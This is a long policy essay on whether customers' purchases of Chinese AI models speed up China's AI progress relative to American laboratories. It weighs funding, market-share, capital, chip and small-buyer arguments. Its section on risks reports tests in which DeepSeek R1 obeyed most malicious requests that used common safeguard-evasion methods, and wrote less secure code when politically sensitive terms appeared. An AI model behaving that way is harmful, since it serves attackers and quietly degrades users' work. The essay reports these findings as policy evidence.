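# Do Customers' AI Purchases Affect How Fast a Rival Country's AI Advances?

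## What customers buy and what is meant by a rival's pace

A firm that wants software to answer its customers' questions can run it on an American AI model or a Chinese one. Airbnb, the American home-rental company, uses both. Its customer-service agent runs on 13 models, including Qwen, from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. The Wire China, a business magazine, reported in 2025 that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, favoured Qwen over OpenAI's ChatGPT because it was "fast and cheap". After the choice drew scrutiny from Congress, Chesky said that Chinese companies had no access to Airbnb's data.

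The general question is whether a customer's choice of supplier changes how fast a rival country's AI improves, compared with what would have happened otherwise. American buyers of Chinese models are the best-documented case, but the reasoning applies to any buyer and any pair of rivals. Here, a *home laboratory* is an AI developer in the customer's own country or an allied one, and a *rival laboratory* is one in the rival country.

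### Five ways to use a rival's model

Chesky could give that answer about data because a firm can use a Chinese model without dealing with the company that made it. Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone may download and run them, usually without paying. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their parameters private and sell access. A customer who wants a rival's model therefore has up to five ways to get it, which differ in who gets the money and who sees the data.

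| Form of purchase | Who receives the money | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model and running it oneself | The owner of the computers; usually nothing goes to the developer | The customer, and potentially its cloud provider |
| Renting the model from a third-party host at home | The host; the developer only under a revenue-sharing deal | The host |
| Paying for the developer's own API | The developer | The developer |
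| Subscribing to the developer's app | The developer | The developer |
| Buying a home product built on the model | The maker of the product, who may or may not pay the developer | The maker, and whoever runs the model for it |

Staff of the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the first method for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). They downloaded the Chinese company Z.ai's model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on their own cloud servers without sending Z.ai any queries. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar commercial case, in which Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into its own system and gave it document-review work previously done by Claude, the American laboratory Anthropic's model. Anthropic lost that work, but Alibaba may have earned nothing from the change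 because it offers Qwen's parameters free.

A *third-party host* is a company that runs another developer's open-weight model and sells access to it. Many customers seem to want this arrangement. In a 2025 survey cited by The Wire China, up to 82% of users were open to Chinese models if they ran on computers outside China. Hosting may not keep money from the developer for long. In August 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about its model Kimi K3, and it wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to Nolan. The companies had not settled who would get access to data or how to audit usage. Under such a deal, part of what an American paid an American cloud for K3 could go to Moonshot.

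An *API* is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and the seller bills by the *token*, a short word or part of one. Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those rates, a customer-service agent that handled a million exchanges a month, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 in each, would cost $550 a month. The requests go to the developer's own machines, and its terms of service and its country's law govern what it may keep. The same is true of requests made through the developer's app. The Kimi app had an estimated 930,000 downloads in the week after K3's release in July 2026, about 86,000 of them in the United States (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from*).

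Buyers of a home product may not know that they are using a rival's model. Harvey, an American legal-technology firm, trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, and the coding tool Cursor has reportedly used versions of Kimi too. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey pays an American company. Whether Moonshot receives any of that fee depends on Harvey's arrangement for using K3, which will be one of the other four in the table or similar to one of them.

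### The laboratories and the distance between them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete at the American frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, while xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China's field is more crowded, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also have their own model families.

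American models still led in November 2026. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale so that analysts can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on that scale by an average of seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

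Official tests in 2026 gave similar figures. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, so it was about six months behind. Kimi K3 followed in July and prompted headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated how far behind K3 was on two indexes. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

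The subject tested matters as much as the index used. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did on an average of 20.

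The gap in the autumn can be roughly estimated from benchmark scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index. K3's preliminary score, from scaling01, was 155.5, which is 10.5 points lower. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 10.5 points take nine months. But the frontier may have sped up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, which would imply a rate nearer 24 points a year and a gap of about five months. These estimates leave out newer models on both sides, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash of September and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 of November. Overall, the gap seems to be about half a year, give or take a few months, with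 a narrower gap in everyday coding and a wider one in cyberattack.

### Pace, capability and breadth of use

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. This figure compares *absolute capability*, which is what the best models can do on a given date. It does not show how long closing the remaining 3% will take, because the last few points on a hard test may take longer than all the earlier ones.

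*Pace* is how fast a country's best models improve. Analysts often express it as months behind the leader, and reporters sometimes look at the time between releases. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models and expects to leave 12 or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Release dates are a crude measure, since a laboratory can ship a small improvement on time or a large one late. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, but that month it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing and much smaller model.

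"Months behind" can also mean two things, as scaling01 points out. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. In July 2026, K3's backward-looking gap was about five months. But based on the overall trend of Chinese models, scaling01 didn't expect them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, until March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months. The forward-looking gap is less certain because it is a forecast, but it is the one a purchase could change, since money paid today can only affect future models.

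The gap can also change without any change in the rival's pace. For example, a home laboratory might be at 160 points and a rival at 153, with both gaining 14 points a year, which puts the rival six months behind. If customers then move their spending to the home laboratory, and it speeds up to 20 points a year while the rival continues at 14, the scores a year later are 180 and 167, and the rival is nearly eight months behind. That may satisfy someone who cares about the lead, but it doesn't help someone who fears what the rival's AI will be able to do in 2028, because the rival is advancing as fast as before.

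*Breadth of use* is another separate measure. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and was the most-used model there in early October, though American models led on Epoch's index. Low prices can make a model popular even when it is well behind the frontier. The American government's instructions to CAISI, as described by its parent agency, NIST, list the capabilities of foreign AI systems and their adoption as separate things to assess. Wide use may in time feed back into capability, but a download count does not establish this, so the claim needs its own argument.

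### What one purchase changes

Suppose a hotel chain pays a rival laboratory $10,000 a month for its API, then moves the work to a home laboratory. To find out whether the rival's income really falls by $10,000 a month, one has to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had the customer chosen differently. The *marginal effect* is the difference this one purchase makes once everyone else has adjusted.

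If the rival has idle machines and nobody else buys more, the marginal effect is the full $10,000. If the rival is turning customers away, the next customer in the queue takes the hotel chain's place and the effect may be zero. Moonshot was in roughly that position in July 2026, when demand for K3 brought it close to capacity and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions, as Chan and O'Brien report. Between these extremes, the rival might cut its price and win $4,000 of new business. The marginal effect is then $6,000, and the $4,000 is the *offset*, the part of a withdrawn purchase that other buyers make up.

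The customer's alternatives also matter. A firm that stops using a Chinese API may switch to an American laboratory, download the same Chinese model and run it itself, or do without AI for that task. The rival loses the same fee in all three cases, but an American laboratory gains income only in the first.

### From payment to capability

A payment speeds up a rival laboratory only if four conditions hold. First, other customers would not have made up for the sale if it had been lost. Second, the laboratory must receive the money, which it generally does not when a customer downloads the model. Third, after paying for the machines that served the customer, it must spend some of the remainder on research (experiments, training runs and the people who design them) rather than on marketing or lower prices. Fourth, its research must have been short of money, so that the extra funds lead to progress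 that would not have happened anyway.

These conditions multiply. If half of a payment is a real gain, half of that reaches the laboratory, and half of what arrives goes into research, then one eighth of the original sum becomes additional research spending. If the research is held up by something other than money, even that eighth speeds it up very little. People familiar with Z.ai's delay, for example, attributed it partly to American laboratories' defences against the copying of their models, and expected further delay from an American rule of 19 November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Neither obstacle is a lack of customers, though a richer company might find it easier to work around them.

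Customers can also affect a rival's pace without sending it money, through *usage data* or imitation. A person who chats with a rival's app for free shows the developer what people ask for and where the model fails, and the developer may be able to train on the conversations. A customer of a revenue-sharing host, by contrast, may send the developer money but no data. As for imitation, Chinese developers have used the output of American models to train their own, a practice that AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes from a Reuters review of more than 300 documents. Even money spent at home might therefore help the rival if it pays for a better model to copy.

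### The mirror case

For a Chinese firm, OpenAI and Anthropic are the rival laboratories, and paying for their services raises the same question in reverse. A European firm first has to decide which countries are its competitors, and it may see the United States as an ally, a competitor or partly both. The chain from payment to capability is the same for these buyers, but they have fewer ways to buy. The leading American models are closed, so foreign customers cannot download them and use them without paying the developer. Refusing them therefore withholds revenue more directly than refusing a free Chinese model does.

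Sometimes a government, rather than the customer, rules out a purchase. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which kept them offline for more than two weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls began. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing platform Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model can create an immediate opening for a Chinese one. How much the interruption hurt Anthropic depends on whether any foreign customers who switched to Z.ai stayed there once the American models returned.

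## The case that buying a rival's AI speeds the rival up

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and Andrew Garbarino of the House Committee on Homeland Security, began investigating Airbnb's use of Qwen on 29 April 2026. They wrote to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, describing reliance on Chinese AI as "not a neutral commercial decision but a national security choice" (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). They also questioned Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and later the delivery company DoorDash. They published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

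People who share the chairmen's view make two arguments about the AI race. The funding argument is that sales give a rival laboratory money, data and credibility, and take money from laboratories at home. The market-share argument is that the country whose models developers build on gains a lasting advantage, even if nobody pays for them.

### The funding argument

In its strongest form, the funding argument has three premises:

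1. A customer who pays a Chinese laboratory gives it income, and often usage data and proof of demand, that it would not otherwise have had.
2. Chinese laboratories are short of money, so part of that income pays for research they would otherwise have dropped or delayed.
3. The customer would otherwise have paid an American laboratory, which now has less to spend on its next model.

If all three are true, the purchase speeds up China's AI, slows down America's and narrows the gap between them.

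Different people have supplied different parts of this argument. The chairmen did not write in their letters to Airbnb and DoorDash that American payments fund Chinese research, nor did Senator Tom Cotton (2026) in a July letter to the Commerce Secretary about American reliance on Chinese models. Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Select Committee in April that China was weak in capital, talent and semiconductors, which supports the premise that Chinese laboratories need the money.

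In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. The committee presented this as a security problem, but the data might also help DeepSeek improve its models.

Evidence that customers want a laboratory's model can help the laboratory even without a sale. In July 2026, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang announced that the company was using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for simpler code-review work and an American model for harder tasks. DoorDash said this combination cost less and scored better on DoorDash's own test than the two Anthropic models it replaced, according to a letter to the company from the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026). Moonshot could show that result to investors and other customers.

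Supporters of this view have said the most about lost American revenue. According to *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), a Free Press essay also carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, American companies would spend about $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power. They are betting that the resulting advances will earn enough to pay for the next ones, and cheap Chinese models make that less likely. Brookings, another Washington think tank, made a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic in a July 2026 briefing, which put Chinese models at about 90% of American capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

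When a customer switches to a cheaper Chinese model, an American laboratory can lose much more revenue than the Chinese one gains. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, compared two models with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20. If a customer moved a billion tokens a month from OpenAI to Moonshot, OpenAI would lose $4,810 a month and Moonshot would gain $1,200. If the customer downloaded Kimi instead, OpenAI would lose just as much and Moonshot would receive nothing.

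Some of the best-known American users are in this last position. Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports Chesky's statement that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid no Chinese developer. In such cases, most of the funding argument rests on the loss to American laboratories. That loss could narrow the gap between the two countries, but it would not change China's own pace.

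Supporters can reply that free use will lead to payment later. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) wrote that the "monetization phase has begun", because new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. That would weaken the funding argument, because Chinese laboratories would give up foreign sales of their best products.

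The committees also found, however, that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Losing an American customer might hardly affect their research if the state would cover the lost revenue, but it would matter more if state support is limited.

The committees also attributed much of China's apparent progress to *distillation*, the practice of training on American models' outputs. A laboratory that can copy an American model cheaply needs less revenue to keep up, but extra sales could still help it pay for training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from selling such data to Chinese laboratories.

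### The market-share argument

The second argument applies even when the model is free to download. Developers who build on a model write tools for it, adapt it to particular jobs and learn how to get good results from it. Their next project is then cheaper if they stay with the same family of models. Other developers can use the tools, so more of them adopt the model, and its home country gains influence over technical standards.

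Cotton wants the United States to benefit from this process. He wrote that global customers should build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Luong says China already benefits from it, as wide adoption leads to faster improvement, which leads to more adoption. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 *derivatives*, or modified versions.

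As evidence that China intends this, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees cited an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

The chairmen's main precedent is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. For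 example, Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model for Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only after an independent developer identified it.

DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, IANS reports. It said that replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If a developer changes the terms for later versions, a firm can keep using the model it has already downloaded, though it still depends on China for future improvements. Switching would be harder for a company that had built its main product on one Chinese model.

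Luong claims that adoption speeds up improvement, but part of her case is about data from China's own factories, logistics networks and robots. American customers do not add to that data by running Qwen on American servers. People who see market share as the contest itself would count wide foreign use as a Chinese success even if it did not speed up Chinese AI.

### From the AI Action Plan to the statements of 2026

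The White House made the market-share argument in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan says open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research. It calls for exporting the full American "stack" of AI hardware, models, software, applications and standards to friendly countries, and warns that those countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals.

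The same day, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies would propose packages of American technology for federal support. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The program applies the market-share argument to foreign buyers, on the reasoning that each country building on American models is one fewer building on Chinese models.

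In 2026, officials talked more about copying than about purchases. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July, he said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable in developing K3 and had trained models on advanced chips it was not authorised to obtain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that the administration could sanction Chinese companies for such distillation.

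American laboratories had made similar complaints in February. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. If these complaints are accurate, copying has sped up Chinese laboratories' progress, but this does not show that sales to American customers also sped it up.

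By November, some officials were looking at customers again. The Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They wanted to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

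### Risks that do not depend on pace

Much of the case against Chinese models would stand even if customers had no effect on China's progress. In the Airbnb letter, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees listed three categories of risk:

- **Censorship.** Chinese law requires AI output to reflect "socialist core values", and the chairmen feared that American products built on these models would spread Chinese government controls on information.
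- **Weak safeguards.** The chairmen cited a government test in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common methods of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. They also cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that politically sensitive terms made DeepSeek more likely to write insecure code.
- **Data exposure.** Chinese law can compel firms to help state intelligence agencies, which puts at risk any sensitive information that a customer sends through a Chinese company's API.

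None of these risks is about how fast a rival's AI advances. They also depend on how a customer uses the model. Running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the third risk, as the committees accepted in their report, but it does little about censorship in the model itself. A customer could therefore have good security reasons to avoid a Chinese model even if doing so would not slow its developer at all.

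The report makes one claim about the size of the gap, that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The committees reached this conclusion after an American laboratory reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But by the committees' own account, Mythos Preview was five months older, so the change from six months is small. The comparison also doesn't show how Z.ai caught up or whether customers contributed.

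### Proposed rules and the law at the end of 2026

Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to extend existing bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to stop all federal contractors from using them. He expected this to protect government work and create demand for American alternatives. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that their proposal for federal work includes a narrow waiver process. If contractors currently download the models for free, these bans would cost Chinese laboratories little revenue at first and would mainly affect market share and American suppliers' sales.

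For private buyers, the chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. A customer who wants to avoid Chinese AI could then check whether a tool such as Cursor contains it. The chairmen cautioned firms against relying on Chinese models, but in the DoorDash letter they acknowledged that companies may choose them for good practical reasons, including cost and less dependence on a few American suppliers.

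This is partly why the chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative. In September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) of the research organisation RAND recommended stronger support for open models and incentives for American firms to license them permissively.

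Some people who accept much of the chairmen's case oppose a general ban. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called a ban a mistake and wants America and its allies to build their own open-weight models. A CNAS researcher argued in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that Chinese models are displacing America's open-source developers, but also opposed a ban. The researcher would rather weaken the Chinese developers directly, and said they build their models using smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation.

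By late 2026, the federal government had not banned private companies from using Chinese models. The War Department barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and some other agencies blocked it internally. The War Department had also listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company, but the chairmen told DoorDash that this did not prohibit private firms from using Moonshot's models. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it but does not stop American companies from downloading its models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), as of October the government had not put any Chinese developer on that list for distillation. The disclosure rule was still under discussion in mid-November, so a company like Airbnb could keep using Qwen without telling its customers.

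## The case that customers' purchases hardly matter

In May 2026, while Congress was investigating Airbnb, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that if an open model has the right licence, "it should matter less where it came from" (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). He was more worried about whether the United States was doing enough to stay at the frontier.

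There are four separate arguments that customers' purchases hardly affect how fast a rival country's AI advances. If any one of them is sound, the purchases it covers hardly matter.

| Argument | Purchases it covers | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Free use: a downloaded model pays its developer nothing | Downloads, hosts that share no revenue, and home products that use either | The developer gains nothing else that matters, such as feedback or later sales |
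| Capital: investors supply far more than foreign customers do | All five forms, but only the money | Investors would put in as much if foreign sales fell |
| Chips: laboratories are short of chips, not cash | All five forms, but only the money | Extra money cannot buy more computing power or anything else that speeds up research |
| Small buyer: one customer's bill is too small to register | All five forms, money and data alike | Each buyer may ignore a tiny effect even if millions of others do the same |

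### Free use

Chesky made the free-use argument when he said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, a blogger with an AI startup, extended the argument to rented models. American companies such as DeepInfra and Cerebras run Chinese models in American data centres, and the Chinese developers have "no visibility into, and generate no revenue from, this usage".

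Jacob Cooke, whose company WPIC runs online shops in Asia for consumer brands, defends downloading models in Yicai's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* (2026). WPIC put Qwen and Kimi on its own servers and trained them further on 15 years of its Chinese sales data. He objected that the sellers of the leading American models would have taken part of every efficiency gain.

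The argument now covers fewer rented models than it did when bturtel made it. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noted that Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and almost every cloud platform is that large, according to the newsletter Interconnected. The American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed an agreement, and Alibaba is preparing similar terms for its next Qwen model, Exploring ChatGPT reports. Firms that run K3 for their own use still pay nothing.

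The argument also doesn't cover customers who buy directly from the developer. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, said of open-weight developers, "They still make money in a number of ways." Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions after other companies start hosting K3.

Free users may also give a developer publicity, as DoorDash did when it announced its switch to Kimi. According to Interconnected, Moonshot opened its later models because its first, which was closed, attracted so little interest. American programmers then found Kimi good and cheap for coding, and the attention probably helped Moonshot win business and investors. A firm that runs a model privately without saying so gives the developer little publicity, but Chesky's public praise of Qwen may have been worth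 more to Alibaba than a modest API contract.

The free-use argument also leaves out the sale that the home laboratory loses. Flo Crivello's startup Lindy, which makes AI assistants for email and calendars, used to spend more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which Crivello said was ten times cheaper and saved millions of dollars, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. bturtel also worries about such losses but expects large American technology companies to keep funding research from their other businesses.

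### Investors' money

DeepSeek is the best example for the capital argument. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. A state AI fund contributed 1 billion, or about 2% of the round. In October DeepSeek reportedly raised another $15.9 billion, according to the research company Sacra.

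These investors don't seem to be demanding quick sales. The Decoder reports that, except for the state fund, they have no voting rights and cannot sell their shares for five years, and that Liang told them beforehand that basic research came ahead of short-term profit. A laboratory with such backing could probably lose many foreign customers without cancelling a training run.

Moonshot is a harder case. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the company raised $3.5 billion in the summer of 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion and was already discussing another round before a stock-market listing. Investors in such a company are partly paying for its expected sales. If foreign customers left, Moonshot could lose their fees and also raise less from investors. A funding round larger than a year's foreign sales therefore doesn't show that those sales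 hardly matter, because they may be one reason investors funded the round.

### Chips

A laboratory with plenty of cash may still be unable to buy the chips it needs. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026. He found them desperate for Nvidia chips and wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that "everyone is limited in progress" by not having more. He thought it obvious that they would buy more if they could, which suggests they have money they cannot spend on chips.

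Other analysts also considered compute central. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was its much larger stock of advanced chips, which would matter even if Chinese models matched American ones. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, traced China's compute shortage to American, Japanese and Dutch export limits on chipmaking technology. Weeks after DeepSeek raised its $7.4 billion, Liang told investors that the company relied on Nvidia chips, according to Chinese press reports of a leaked transcript, which Fortune (2026) described as unverified.

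If chips limit a laboratory's progress, a new customer could even slow it down, because answering the customer's requests uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. But this depends on which chips serve the customer. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips, the number Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had, could handle DeepSeek's current customer demand and much of the later training that refines a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, so customers whose requests go to Huawei chips may take little computing power from those runs.

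The chip argument fails if money can buy computing power some other way. A Chinese laboratory might rent chips abroad, as far as American rules allow, or buy more of the weaker Chinese ones. Cunningham calculates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Even so, 50,000 to 100,000 Huawei chips of that class, available for much of a year, could support most of the development of a model on K3's scale. If Huawei can supply that many, Chinese laboratories are short of computing power partly because they are short of money.

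Some evidence suggests that money does matter. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan blamed the startups' lack of compute on both export controls and limited capital. TMTPost reports that DeepSeek planned to spend its first funding round mainly on computing infrastructure, staff and model development, so it presumably expected the money to buy some of what it lacked.

The angel investor Jun Xu rejects the chip argument: "China's AI problem isn't chips or models or supply—it's demand." According to Ngai and Leung (2026) in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, Xu reasons that AI companies earn money by doing office work, and that office workers are paid much less in China. Ngai and Leung add that China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's, which pushes Chinese AI companies to look for customers abroad. If Xu is right, demand is what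 Chinese laboratories have most trouble finding at home, and foreign buyers provide it.

### One customer's bill

The small-buyer argument is that a single customer's spending and usage are too small to matter. If the hotel chain spent its $10,000 a month on DeepSeek, that would be $120,000 a year, about one part in 62,000 of DeepSeek's first funding round. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's API and business customers use between 3 and 10 trillion tokens a day. The customer-service agent priced earlier, which handles a million exchanges a month, would use about 83 million tokens a day, at most one part in 36,000 of that total.

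This argument is broader than the other three. It applies to the customer's data as well as its money. It also applies to the sale a home laboratory loses, since one hotel chain's bill is tiny beside OpenAI's revenue too.

But this argument applies equally to every other buyer. If 10,000 firms each pay DeepSeek $120,000 a year, the company receives $1.2 billion a year, about a sixth of its first funding round. Each firm could truthfully say that its own bill made no visible difference. Buyers who use OpenRouter already send about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's models, or 11% to 37% of the demand Cunningham estimates, though some of that traffic may go to other companies' copies of the models.

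A government deciding whether to ban Chinese models cannot use this argument, because its decision covers all buyers. An individual firm can use it only if it has a reason to judge its own purchase separately from everyone else's, and philosophers disagree about when that is justified.

### What refusing cheap models costs at home

Some defenders of Chinese models go further and claim that avoiding these models would weaken the United States. They made this case most prominently in July 2026, in two open letters responding to reports of a possible ban.

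The first came from the Little Tech Association, a new group representing nearly 200 startups. It said American leadership required strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that Suhail Doshi, a member who founded the startup Particle, predicted a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and force the rest to spend money on Anthropic.

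Larger companies signed the second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which warned that early restrictions on open models could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". By August it had 235 signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the letter's economic argument was that open models let an organisation use a cheap model for routine work and save the most capable ones for hard problems.

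Supporters of the letters have figures on how widely Americans use Chinese models. *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that nearly half of the startups in one survey had products that ran directly on Chinese open-weight models. It also puts the Chinese share of American token use as high as 46%. These figures show that a ban would affect many firms, but they don't measure how much the United States would produce without the models.

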